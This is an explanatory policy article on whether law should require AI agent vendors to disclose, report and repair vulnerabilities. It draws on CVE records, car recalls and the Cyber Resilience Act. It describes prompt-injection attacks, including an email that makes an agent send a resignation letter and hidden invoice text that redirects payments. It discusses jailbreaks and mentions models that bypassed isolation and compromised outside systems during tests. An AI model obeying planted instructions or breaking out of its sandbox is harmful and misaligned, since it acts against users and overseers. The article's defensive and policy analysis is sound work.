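# Mandatory disclosure and recall for vulnerabilities in deployed AI agent products

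## Agent products, software vulnerabilities and product recalls

An AI agent product is a marketed system in which an AI model plans and carries out actions through software tools on a user's behalf. It can read and answer email, edit and run source code, or fill in forms on a website. The user gives it access to the files, accounts and credentials it needs for these tasks. It also reads text written by strangers, so a weakness in the product can let an outsider act with the user's authority.

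Car makers must by law notify owners of dangerous defects and repair them free of charge. Software makers have long published known weaknesses and issued updates, but mostly voluntarily. The policy question is whether the law should require companies that sell AI agents to disclose exploitable weaknesses, notify the people affected and release fixes.

### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own turns text into more text. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, argue that it becomes an agent only inside a harness, the ordinary software that feeds the model its input, runs the actions it requests and enforces limits on them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) summarizes the process: "The model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes." The harness sends the model the user's request, and the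 model answers with an action, such as opening a web page. The harness opens the page, adds its contents to the text and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the job is finished or a limit stops it.

Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components and illustrate them with a research agent that works through a web browser. Its tools let it search, open pages, extract text from PDFs and write notes. Its standing instructions tell it to prefer primary sources and to flag conflicting evidence. Its memory keeps the list of sources and findings across a session. Its permissions let it search and read automatically but require the user's approval before it signs in anywhere, uploads a file or submits a form. A sandbox, a technical boundary around the running program, confines it to certain websites and one project folder.

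A model may fail to follow standing instructions, which are only more text for it to read, but a permission check is code and applies regardless of what the model outputs. Permissions and sandboxes can also fail separately. For example, an agent can delete the wrong files inside a sandbox that is working correctly.

The harness strongly affects safety. In July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed their isolation and compromised outside systems during internal security tests run without the safeguards of the company's released products. OpenAI then built a new test and found that a production harness and its instructions could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. Gertler and colleagues, who recount the episode, warn that the figure applies only to that test. Still, it suggests that a vendor can sometimes make an agent much safer without changing the model, and that a careless change to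 the harness could make the agent much less safe.

### Who can change an agent after sale

*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) likens the model to an engine and the harness to everything else that makes a drivable vehicle. The comparison holds until the product is sold. After that, a traditional car stays the same until somebody works on it, whereas several different parties may change parts of an agent overnight. Which parties can do this depends largely on how the vendor supplies the product.

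A hosted agent runs on the vendor's servers, and the vendor can change it for everyone at once. ChatGPT Agent, for example, works inside a virtual computer that OpenAI operates.

An installed agent's harness runs on the user's machine or build system, while the model usually runs on the vendor's servers. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, is an example. According to Anthropic's installation guide, the standard version by default downloads updates in the background and applies them at the next start. Users can turn this off or install a particular older version, and employers can set the range of versions that will start. Most package managers, the tools many programmers use to install software, don't update Claude Code unless the user upgrades it manually or sets up automatic upgrades.

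Self-hosted agents, which are often open source, run wherever the user installs them, and their makers do not control updates. In OpenClaw, a well-known example, the updater is off until the user turns it on, according to OpenClaw's *Automatic updates*.

| Part | Hosted agent | Installed agent | Self-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Vendor or its model supplier | Vendor or its model supplier | User chooses it; an outside supplier may still change it |
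| Harness code | Vendor | Vendor issues updates; user or employer can delay or refuse them | User |
| Tools | Vendor, plus outside companies that run connected services | The same, plus the user who adds tools | User, plus outside companies |
| Standing instructions | Vendor for its own, user for any additions | Vendor for its own, user or employer for additions | User |
| Permissions | Vendor sets the options; user or employer chooses among them | Vendor sets the defaults; user or employer adjusts them | User |
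| Memory | Agent writes it; vendor stores it | Agent writes it, often to the user's disk | Agent writes it; user controls the storage |

The company that sells an agent may not control the model inside it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Of these, 23 were fully closed and seven had an open-source harness or framework. Nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. A company that builds on someone else's model can rewrite its harness but cannot retrain the model, and one change by the model's maker can alter many products.

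An agent product can change without any decision by its vendor. An outside tool can become malicious after the user has vetted it and still be trusted, which security researchers call a rug pull. Some agents edit their own tools and configuration as they work. If an attacker's text gets into an agent's memory, it may stay there after the vendor fixes the flaw that let it in.

### Prompt injection and ordinary coding errors

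In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a harmless demonstration on the agent in the company's web browser. An automated attacker, which OpenAI had trained to look for such attacks, placed an email in a user's inbox. The email contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated the instructions as genuine and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

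This happened without anyone breaking into the browser. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares prompt injection to phishing, except that the model is deceived instead of a person. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the cause lies in how language models work. A model only predicts the next token, a word or fragment of one, from all the text so far, and it has no firm boundary within that text between instructions to obey and data to work on.

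Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a box on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats a visitor's input as a command. David C sees no equivalent for current language models and thinks there may never be one. OpenAI has a commercial reason to be more hopeful, but it also considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". After finding the class of attacks that included the resignation email, the company trained a new version of the model against them, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and gave the new model to all Atlas users. Such an update makes attacks harder, but some planted instructions may still work.

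Other vulnerabilities are ordinary coding errors in the harness. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-pmw4-pwvc-3hx2* (2025) describes one in Claude Code, which was supposed to stay within the folder the user had opened. The harness compared only the beginnings of folder names, so an agent confined to a folder called "accounts" could also reach a neighbouring one called "accounts-private". The fix was to compare the full locations. The advisory lists the first repaired version, which users with automatic updates received automatically. Anthropic also forced old versions to update.

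An attacker can combine the two weaknesses. To exploit the folder error, an attacker first had to get untrusted text in front of the model. Repairing the harness did not make the model harder to mislead, but it removed one thing a misled model could do. David C recommends this approach, using fixed rules outside the model to limit the damage when an injection succeeds.

### What CVE records and car recalls are for

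A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record gives one publicly known vulnerability a unique number. The folder error in Claude Code, for instance, is CVE-2025-54794. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, the records are meant to help security professionals confirm that they are discussing the same issue and coordinate their response. The CVE Program counts more than 400 partner organisations in 40 countries. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes how the shared number allows a scanner to match the flaw to the machines that have it, the supplier to ship a fix, and the security team to check that the fix has arrived. A CVE number does not oblige anyone to repair the flaw. It is also of little use to people without a scanner or a security team, which includes most people who use an agent at home.

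A car recall is meant to remove a dangerous defect from vehicles that people already own. In the United States, it begins when the manufacturer or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, determines that a vehicle poses an unreasonable safety risk or fails a minimum standard. NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls* explains that the manufacturer must then try to notify the owners and must provide a free remedy. The remedy is usually a repair, but it can be a replacement or a refund, and in rare cases the company buys the vehicle back. NHTSA applies the same duty to software defects that make a car unreasonably dangerous. A recall therefore creates an obligation to the individual owner, which a CVE record does not.

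### Four duties that can come apart

Proposals to treat AI agents like cars or other software tend to combine four duties: publishing the vulnerability, reporting it to an authority, telling affected users, and repairing or withdrawing the product. A hypothetical case shows why these duties need to be considered separately.

Suppose a company sells Tallyman, an installed agent that reads a small firm's email, matches invoices to orders and prepares payments. An error in the harness makes it skip the owner's approval of a payment when the invoice contains a certain line of text. Criminals have already exploited the error against a few customers.

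The company could publish a full description and obtain a CVE record the same afternoon. But a bakery with six employees would probably never see it, and with no fix available, its copy of Tallyman would keep paying forged invoices. Publishing before a fix exists would also show other criminals how to carry out the attack.

The company could instead send a prompt and thorough report on the attacks to a government agency in confidence, and the bakery would still know nothing about them.

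An email advising every customer to turn off payments for now would protect only those who read it and acted on it, and it would not fix the error. It also would not help a rival company that had built the same faulty component into its own product, because the rival's engineers would have no public record to find.

The company might instead repair Tallyman overnight and say nothing, which security specialists call a silent fix. Customers who accept automatic updates would be safe by morning. Customers who had chosen to stay on an older version would not know they had a reason to update. Nothing would prompt the firms that criminals had robbed the week before to check their bank statements or change the passwords that Tallyman held. Withdrawing the product from sale would do even less on its own, since every installed copy would keep running.

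Real advisories already show some of these combinations. In February 2026 the GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026) described another error in Claude Code, which let the agent write files outside its permitted folder without asking. Users with automatic updates already had the repair, and the advisory told everyone else to install it themselves. Microsoft repaired a hosted flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot on its own servers and published a CVE record purely for transparency, with nothing for users to do. Because users of a hosted agent have no repair to install, a duty to tell them about a repaired flaw would have to be justified by what an attacker may have seen or done before the repair.

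### Voluntary practice and the first legal duties

Much of what vendors now do about weaknesses in agents is voluntary. Staufer and colleagues found bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, or vulnerability disclosure programmes for 18 of their 30 agents. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries in their index. They conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. However, their evidence comes almost entirely from public documents, and a company that documents little may still repair its product quickly, so the evidence supports compulsory disclosure more strongly than compulsory repair.

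People who find flaws in AI systems also have trouble reporting them. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found that many researchers did not know which reporting channels existed. Organisations that received a report did not by default pass it on to others, even though one flaw may affect several companies' products, so the finder often had to submit it repeatedly.

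European law has begun to replace part of this voluntary practice. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. Most of the Act's other duties start in December 2027. The reporting duty covers vulnerabilities that a malicious actor has already used, and reporting them to the authorities does not by itself fix them.

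The analogy with car recalls does not easily settle how much further the law should go. A recall assumes that the maker can remove the defect and find the owner. The folder error in Claude Code fits that pattern fairly well, but prompt injection does not. A law that required vendors to remedy prompt injection would have to define when an agent counts as repaired if it still follows some planted instructions.

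## What counts as a vulnerability in an agent

Lawmakers have to define "vulnerability" before they can require vendors to disclose or repair vulnerabilities. Security researchers, safety engineers and product lawyers describe faults in different terms, and a fault that qualifies under one term may not qualify under another.

### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities, incidents and defects

Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" as the broadest term, for any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A flaw need not involve malice or have hurt anyone yet. An incident is an event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy, and a hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. They define "vulnerability" in the same words as "hazard", adding only that safety engineers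 favour "hazard" and security professionals favour "vulnerability".

The everyday meaning of "vulnerability" is too loose for a statute. Security work usually defines it more narrowly, as a weakness that someone can exploit to break a product's security, so the term presupposes an adversary.

"Defect" is a term from product law that does not imply a vulnerability. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A product can therefore work as its designers intended and still be defective.

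Tallyman, the hypothetical invoice agent, illustrates all five terms. The error that lets a line of text bypass the owner's approval is a vulnerability, and was one even before any criminal knew about it. The bakery's payment of a forged invoice is an incident. Suppose Tallyman also sometimes pays an invoice twice when a supplier sends a reminder. With no attacker involved, this is a flaw and a hazard. It is probably also a defect, since buyers can reasonably expect payment software not to pay twice. It becomes a vulnerability once a dishonest supplier learns to send reminders on purpose, even though the code hasn't changed.

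### Three coding agents and three responses

At the Black Hat USA conference on 5 August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Gemini CLI (Google) and Codex (OpenAI). Software projects often run such agents unattended in their build systems, for instance to sort bug reports that anyone can post. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged tested each agent on its vendor's own code repository with default settings, so the vendors could not attribute the flaws to customer error. In each case, a stranger's text reached the agent, one part of the harness treated something as safe, and a later part acted on it with greater authority. This let the attacker steal credentials or take over the agent's next run.

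Google took the findings most seriously. Its April 2026 advisory, reproduced in the open-source vulnerability database OSV as *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), gives them the maximum severity score of 10. Google had deliberately designed Gemini CLI to trust the folder it was working in when it ran unattended. It called this behavior "potentially risky" and reversed it, warning customers that some of their automated jobs would stop working properly until they changed their settings.

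Anthropic repaired Claude Code several times, because Meged found a new way in after each of the first two patches. The last finding became CVE-2026-54316. The harness had approved a certain website in advance, so a misled agent could leak data through it without asking the user. The Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명*, reports Anthropic's explanation that an attacker first had to get untrusted content into the text the model reads. That condition protects a programmer who uses the agent only on their own files, but it offers almost no protection when the agent's job is to sort bug reports from strangers. The condition affects who is at risk, but the weakness is still a vulnerability, and Anthropic published a record and a fix. For one of Meged's earlier routes, however, 송 found neither a CVE record nor a published repaired version, although Witts reports that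 the vendors have patched everything.

According to Novee's public account, as reported by 송, OpenAI's position was that the Codex sandbox had behaved exactly as documented. OpenAI issued no CVE record or patched version, but it changed the workflow in its own repository to separate two Codex runs that had shared a folder and to restrict what Codex could write. It also added guidance that customers should treat instruction files in a repository as untrusted input.

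OpenAI's view has some merit. Meged did not break out of the sandbox, and the weakness was in how one workflow used Codex, so there was no faulty release of Codex to list in a CVE record. But the workflow was OpenAI's own, and if OpenAI had set it up unsafely, its customers could hardly be expected to do better. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable. Their scanners cannot flag the problem without a CVE record.

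Anthropic has used the same defence for a separate finding by the researcher Kevin Breen, which 송 describes. Once a developer has marked a repository as trusted, a malicious change that someone later proposes to it can make Claude Code run commands on the developer's computer. Anthropic says the product is meant to work this way and does not consider it a vulnerability. The argument is stronger here than it was for Codex, because the developer did grant trust. Still, the developer trusted the repository as it stood that day, and probably did not mean to trust whatever strangers might propose later.

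An agent's behaviour should count as a vulnerability if it lets an outsider make the agent do something that neither the user nor the vendor meant to let that outsider do. This test is better than excluding all documented behaviour, which would let a vendor exempt a vulnerability by describing it in the manual. It is also better than ignoring the intended design, which would make every useful permission look like a weakness, because people buy coding agents to run commands. All three of Meged's findings meet the test, and Breen's arguably does too.

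### Success rates, versions and permissions

Unlike ordinary software, which usually responds to the same input in the same way, agents often respond differently because vendors typically have the model choose among likely next words partly at random. The same planted text may therefore fail on one attempt and work on a later one.

A 1% success rate will not deter an attacker who can send emails for almost nothing. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. By the 299th try, it exceeds 95%.

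Low success rates can also mislead the vendor. If a reported attack works 1% of the time, an engineer who tries it 20 times has about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of never seeing it work, and may close the report as not reproducible.

In practice the tries may not be independent. An attack might always work on the one user in 100 whose settings allow it, and never on anyone else. Then 100 tries against one randomly chosen user have a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, while one try against each of 100 randomly chosen users has about a 63% chance. A success rate means little unless the tester also reports whether the tries varied the user or the settings, or only repeated the same test.

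Version numbers are another difficulty, because the number on the user's machine stays the same when a vendor changes the model on its servers, and a weakness may appear or vanish with the change. Version numbers do make it possible to find affected copies in unexpected places. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official record for CVE-2026-54316, lists every release from 0.2.54 up to but not including 2.1.163 as affected. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* identifies release 2.1.138 inside OpenShift Dev Spaces, a Red Hat product for programmers.

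Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. A user may reach a Claude model, for instance, through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

Whether an agent is vulnerable depends on its permissions as much as its version. Google limited its advisory to unattended use of Gemini CLI, so the same release could be vulnerable in a build system and unaffected on a programmer's computer. Microsoft (2026) found a related weakness in the Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code automatically on GitHub, and pointed out that engineers designed build workflows for predictable automation rather than for agents. The Hacker News (2026), writing about weaknesses in the same tool, advised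 users to install the repaired version and then check their own settings. Many projects had copied an unsafe example configuration, and updating the tool would not correct their copies.

### Why severity scores are a poor legal threshold

A law could try to avoid these difficulties by covering only serious vulnerabilities. The usual measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10. An analyst records, among other things, whether an attack works over a network, whether it needs the user to do something, and how badly it could expose or alter data or interrupt a service. A formula turns these answers into the score, and 9 or more counts as critical.

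Two of the Black Hat findings received CVE records. Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE) lists scores for them under two editions of the scoring system in its entries *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) and *CVE-2026-12537* (2026).

| Finding | CVSS 4.0 | CVSS 3.x |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-54316 | 6.0 (medium) | 9.1 (critical) |
| Gemini CLI, CVE-2026-12537 | 10.0 (critical) | 7.8 (high) |

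The two editions rank the findings in opposite order. A law that applied only to critical vulnerabilities would cover just one of the two products, Gemini CLI under one edition and Claude Code under the other.

The choice of edition explains only part of the difference. Google's advisory gives a score of 10.0 under version 3.1, well above the 7.8 in the Spanish entry. For Claude Code, analysts also made different assumptions about the same attack. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), a Croatian entry, shows that the 9.1 score is based on a serious risk of altered data and no user involvement. The score in the official record is based on no risk of altered data and some passive involvement. The official record seems right about the data, since it describes a leak. Both assumptions about user involvement are reasonable, because somebody at a desk has to set the agent to work on the poisoned material,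 but nobody has to in an automated build system. Cybersecurity Help's *Permissive List of Allowed Inputs in Claude Code* (2026), an entry in a third database, rates the weakness "Low".

Analysts disagree about severity scores for ordinary software too, and Red Hat warns that its scores may differ from other organisations' because they depend on the software's version and how it was built. Agents are harder to score. CVSS 4.0 records the conditions an attack depends on only as "none" or "present", so an attack that works half the time and one that works once in 10,000 tries could get the same entry. The damage also depends on what each user has allowed the agent to reach. A legal threshold would be more stable if it named consequences, such as an outsider being able to read credentials or make payments, and used the score only as supporting evidence.

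### What vendors accept as a vulnerability

Vendors that invite outsiders to report weaknesses already have to decide what counts as a vulnerability. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors do this. They drew the vendors from product lists in nine AI categories compiled by Gartner, a market research firm. They collected 168 documents by searching for disclosure policies on the vendors' websites, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines.

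Forty-eight vendors mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and classified each by theme. To check the method, two of them independently classified the same 100 passages. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers also used archived pages to trace how the policies had changed.

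In the sample, 96 vendors, or 36%, had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, including a security email address. Only 48, or 18%, mentioned AI risks, so a researcher can rarely tell in advance whether a vendor will accept a report about AI. The 18% figure is a poor measure of what vendors repair. The company behind Cursor, a coding tool, had patched a vulnerability that began with prompt injection, although its policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities.

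Vendors agreed most when their policies described what an attacker could achieve. Nine policies accepted reports of improper access to data and eight accepted failures of authorisation, and none excluded either. Vendors disagreed more when the policies named a technique or a kind of output. Ten accepted prompt injection and four excluded it. Three accepted jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its maker's rules, and eight excluded them. Harmful or insecure output was in scope ten times and out of scope twelve times. Hallucinations, or false statements by the model, were in scope once and out of scope six times. These numbers are small, but the pattern supports a legal definition based on what an outsider can do rather than on the name of the attack.

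The most common reason for an exclusion, given by eight vendors, was that the issue had no demonstrable impact. Seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said such problems could not be reliably reproduced, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch such problems. These are sensible grounds for deciding which reports to pay for, but they would make poor legal exemptions. A strict rule on reproducibility would exclude an attack that works once in 100 tries, and an exemption for expected behaviour would have excused Google from changing Gemini CLI.

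### When a duty should begin

A legal duty also needs a trigger, because a deadline such as "within 30 days" must be counted from a specific event. Three candidates are the vendor learning of a weakness, a demonstration that somebody can exploit it, and evidence that a malicious actor has done so.

The vendor's knowledge is the earliest of these triggers. In *Clinejection*, Khan describes a weakness that could have let attackers publish malware to millions of developers through the official releases of Cline, a coding agent. Khan says Cline fixed it only after he made it public, though he had tried several times to contact the company. If knowledge were the trigger, the clock would have started when Cline received his first message. But many reports are mistaken or trivial. A vendor could also stay ignorant by making itself hard to reach, so this trigger would work only alongside a duty to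 maintain a reporting channel, which more than a third of the vendors in Piao and colleagues' sample lacked.

Requiring a demonstrated exploit would filter out much of the speculation. All of Meged's findings would qualify, since he showed each attack working against a real repository with default settings. For agents, the law would also have to specify how often an attack must work. One documented success in a realistic set-up should be enough, because even a small chance of success adds up quickly over repeated attempts. The burden of demonstrating exploits would fall on outside researchers, who need permission to test products and sometimes expensive access to them.

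EU law requires reports to authorities when a vulnerability is actively exploited. This trigger produces the fewest false alarms but often comes too late. On 23 June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of CVE-2026-54316, so this trigger would not have required a report, even though the weakness affected every release since 0.2.54. Exploitation could also have gone unnoticed, because the leak would have looked like ordinary downloads from a popular website. In other cases, attackers were ahead of the public. RyotaK (2026) notes in *Poisoning Claude Code* that attackers had exploited variants of the misconfigurations he describes before his article came out. The Hacker News reports that a similar combination of an agent sorting bug reports, broad permissions and prompt injection had already led to an attack on a software supply chain.

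The publication of a CVE record, a fourth option, can come months after the vendor's advisory. Google's advisory on Gemini CLI appeared on 24 April, but the CVE record did not appear until 24 June.

The law can set different triggers for different duties. A vendor could be required to investigate when it learns of a weakness, and to prepare a repair when someone demonstrates an exploit. Active exploitation could justify an urgent warning to users even before the repair is ready.

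### Jailbreaks and harm without an attacker

One argument for applying the same duties to jailbreaks is that they can hurt people who never agreed to the risk. For example, a user might jailbreak a coding agent and have it break into someone else's computer. Another is that some jailbreaks work on many companies' models, so a report to one developer could help the others.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty partly because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That argument is fair for a chatbot that only produces text, but weaker for an agent whose session reaches other people's systems. Google also argues that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. That is a reason not to require developers to eliminate jailbreaks, but developers could still be required to report them. The strongest objection to notifying users and publishing details is that notice doesn't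 protect users when they are the ones carrying out the jailbreak, and publication would help others copy it. A confidential report to other developers or to an authority makes more sense.

Some jailbreaks are also ordinary vulnerabilities. A customer who jailbreaks a shop's support agent and obtains another customer's address is an outsider who has misused the shop's access. The vendor should then owe the same duties as for any other vulnerability.

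Harm without an attacker is harder to classify. A bakery that loses money because Tallyman paid twice is no better off than one that loses it to a forger, and car recalls do not depend on whether anybody tampered with the brakes. Piao and colleagues also found that content safety problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, made up 41% of publicly reported AI incidents, but 5% of vendors accepted reports about them as vulnerabilities. Those incidents come largely from news coverage and often concern what a system wrote rather than what an agent did, but they suggest that security channels miss a good deal of harm.

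Agents make mistakes all the time, and a duty to report every one would make the serious cases hard to spot. A recall-style threshold, based on how often the agent makes the mistake and how much damage it does, would suit accidents better than a test designed for attacks. The rules on secrecy should differ too. Keeping a vulnerability quiet until a fix is ready can protect users from attackers, but delaying disclosure when there is no attacker mainly protects the vendor.

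The person who discovers a problem often cannot tell which kind it is. The bakery owner sees only that the money is gone. The reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built accepts flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents through a single form and sorts them with a few early questions, so the owner could report the double payment without knowing whether it was a mistake or a theft.

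## Which company owes the duty

The bakery owner's report helps only if it reaches a company that can act on it. Several companies usually contribute to an agent, and the one that learns of a weakness may be unable to fix it or contact the people at risk.

### Four companies behind one payment

Suppose Tallyman's vendor wrote only the harness and pays a model developer for access to a language model. A third company makes the connector, which extracts text from invoices attached to emails. A bookkeeping firm set Tallyman up for its clients, including the bakery, and turned off the approval step for payments below €500 to save time.

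A forger sends the bakery an invoice that appears to come from its flour supplier. It contains an instruction, in white text on a white page, for the agent to save new bank details for that supplier. The connector extracts the hidden line along with the visible text, the model follows it, and the harness changes the details without asking anyone for confirmation. The next flour bill is for €480, which is low enough to be paid without the owner's approval, so the money goes to the forger.

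Any of the four companies could have prevented this, but they differ in what they could know and do.

| Company | Could it know of the weakness? | Could it repair it? | Could it reach the bakery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its servers process the hidden text, but it may not see what the harness does with the model's answer | It can make the model harder to mislead, though not immune | No, its customer is Tallyman's vendor |
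| Harness vendor | Yes, through its own tests or a report | It can require approval for every change of bank details | Through the product itself; its email list may contain only the bookkeeper |
| Connector maker | It can find out that the connector extracts hidden text, but may not know that an agent acts on it | It can remove hidden text | Probably not |
| Bookkeeping firm | It may be the first to notice the missing money, without knowing the cause | It can restore the approval step for its own clients | Yes, by telephone |

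The bookkeeper is best placed to warn the bakery but cannot change the code. The harness vendor can make the most dependable repair, a fixed rule about bank details, which would protect every bookkeeper's clients. The model developer's repair would be less reliable but would also help users of other companies' agents. A law that gave every duty to one company would not make use of what the others can do, while one that gave every duty to all four would let each wait for the others.

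### How US law divides responsibility for a car

A car also contains parts from many companies, but in the US, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and noncompliance responsibility* makes the vehicle manufacturer responsible for any safety defect in the car or its original equipment. In a letter about a defective fan, NHTSA confirmed that the manufacturers of vehicles containing the fan would have to recall and remedy it. The maker of a replacement part is responsible for defects in that part.

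Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), if a defective original part went to only one vehicle manufacturer, a report from either the part's maker or the vehicle manufacturer counts for both. If the part went to several, its maker must report on the part, and each vehicle manufacturer must report on its own vehicles. *Part IV Navigating NHTSA*, a guide by the law firm Honigman, adds that a supplier may sometimes choose to file the report and run the recall itself.

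Much of this would carry over to Tallyman. The model resembles an original part that several manufacturers use, so its developer would report the weakness in the model, while each agent vendor would report on its own agent and provide the remedy. The vendor would also be responsible for any connector that came with Tallyman. If the bookkeeper added a connector later, the connector's maker would be responsible, because it would be more like a replacement part.

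The comparison is weaker in other respects. A model developer can change the model inside many companies' agents overnight, which a brake supplier cannot do with brakes on cars already on the road. A car manufacturer can switch to a sound brake from another supplier, but switching models might not help Tallyman's vendor, because other language models can also follow planted instructions. The US rules also have no obvious counterpart to the bookkeeping firm, which changed no code but decided which payments needed approval.

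### The manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act

European law also starts with the company whose name is on the product. The Cyber Resilience Act defines a manufacturer as a person or company that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name or trademark, even free of charge. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's guidance, a company that assembles bought-in components into a new product is the manufacturer of the whole product. That describes both Tallyman's vendor and Red Hat, which ships Claude Code inside its OpenShift Dev Spaces product.

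Such an integrator must take reasonable care in choosing components, including free open-source ones. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the component's maker or maintainer and deal with the problem in its own product. It must also share any fix it has written. According to Addleshaw Goddard, it need not pass on a report when it can confirm that the maintainer already knows, or when the component no longer has a maintainer. If there is no maintainer, the integrator has to deal with the weakness alone.

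The Act requires less reporting of vulnerabilities in shared components than the US rule does. An integrator must tell the authorities about a component's vulnerability only if attackers have exploited it in the integrator's own product. If ten vendors' agents contain the same faulty connector and attackers exploit it in only one of them, the other nine vendors don't have to report it. Those nine may have to learn of the danger from the connector's maker or from public records.

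The bookkeeping firm would become a manufacturer if it sold Tallyman under its own brand, or if it made a "substantial modification" and supplied the result to others. A substantial modification is a change that affects the product's compliance with the Act's security requirements or alters its intended purpose. If the firm made such a change and supplied the result, its duties would cover the modified part, or the whole product if the change affected the security of the whole. Turning off an approval step through a setting the vendor provides would probably not qualify. The firm would then have no manufacturer's duties under the Act, although it might still be liable to the bakery under other law.

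### When the model is part of the product

The model developer's position depends on what the Act calls remote data processing. The Act treats some software on distant servers as part of the product on the user's machine. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by a security consultancy, sets out three conditions, all of which must be met:

- The processing takes place at a distance.
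- Without it, the product could not perform one of its functions.
- The manufacturer designed and developed the software, or someone else did so under the manufacturer's responsibility.

A remote service can count as part of a product no matter who operates the servers. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) gives the example of an industrial robot that picks up parts. The robot sends camera images to a remote service, which calculates where a part is and sends back commands. The service counts as part of the robot because the robot's manufacturer developed the software.

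A coding agent depends on its model in much the same way. Claude Code therefore seems to meet all three conditions, because Anthropic makes both the harness and the model. Tallyman fails the third, because its vendor only buys access to a model that its developer also offers to other customers. The draft gives a similar example, an e-reader that stores books on another company's general-purpose service. The e-reader's manufacturer must treat that service like a component, assess its risks and build protections into its own product. Applying these examples to language models is a fairly direct inference.

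The same model can therefore be part of a regulated product when its developer sells the agent, and only a component when another company sells it. Tallyman's vendor would have to tell the developer about a weakness in the model. But the guidance does not treat a developer that sells only remote access to its model as the manufacturer of a product, so the Act would not require the developer to fix the weakness.

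The draft suggests that manufacturers protect themselves by contract, for instance by obtaining assurances that suppliers handle vulnerabilities properly. It also encourages manufacturers to make sure suppliers tell them about changes. A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small agent vendor will find it harder, since nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied depended on three families of models.

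The draft leaves another gap when the model changes. Even a major change to an outside company's cloud service does not count as a substantial modification of the product that uses it. The vendor may have to reconsider the risks, add protections or find another supplier, but a new model that is easier to mislead would not by itself require a new assessment of whether the agent complies with the Act. An update from the vendor could require one if it introduced security risks that were not foreseen in the original assessment. Addleshaw Goddard's examples are a material change in data flows and a new interface that outsiders can reach.

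### Which agents the Act covers

On 27 July 2026 the European Commission approved the final text of its guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act. *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu, notes that formal adoption would follow once all the language versions were ready. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, explains that the Act covers software that users download, install or otherwise receive so they can run it on their side. It generally does not cover software that runs elsewhere and is only accessed remotely. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

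| Agent | Does the Act cover it? | Who has duties under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Installed coding agent | Yes | The company that markets it |
| Browser extension | Yes | The company that markets it |
| Purely web-based agent | Generally no | Usually nobody |
| Free open-source agent | It depends on who publishes it and how they earn money | A manufacturer, a steward or nobody |

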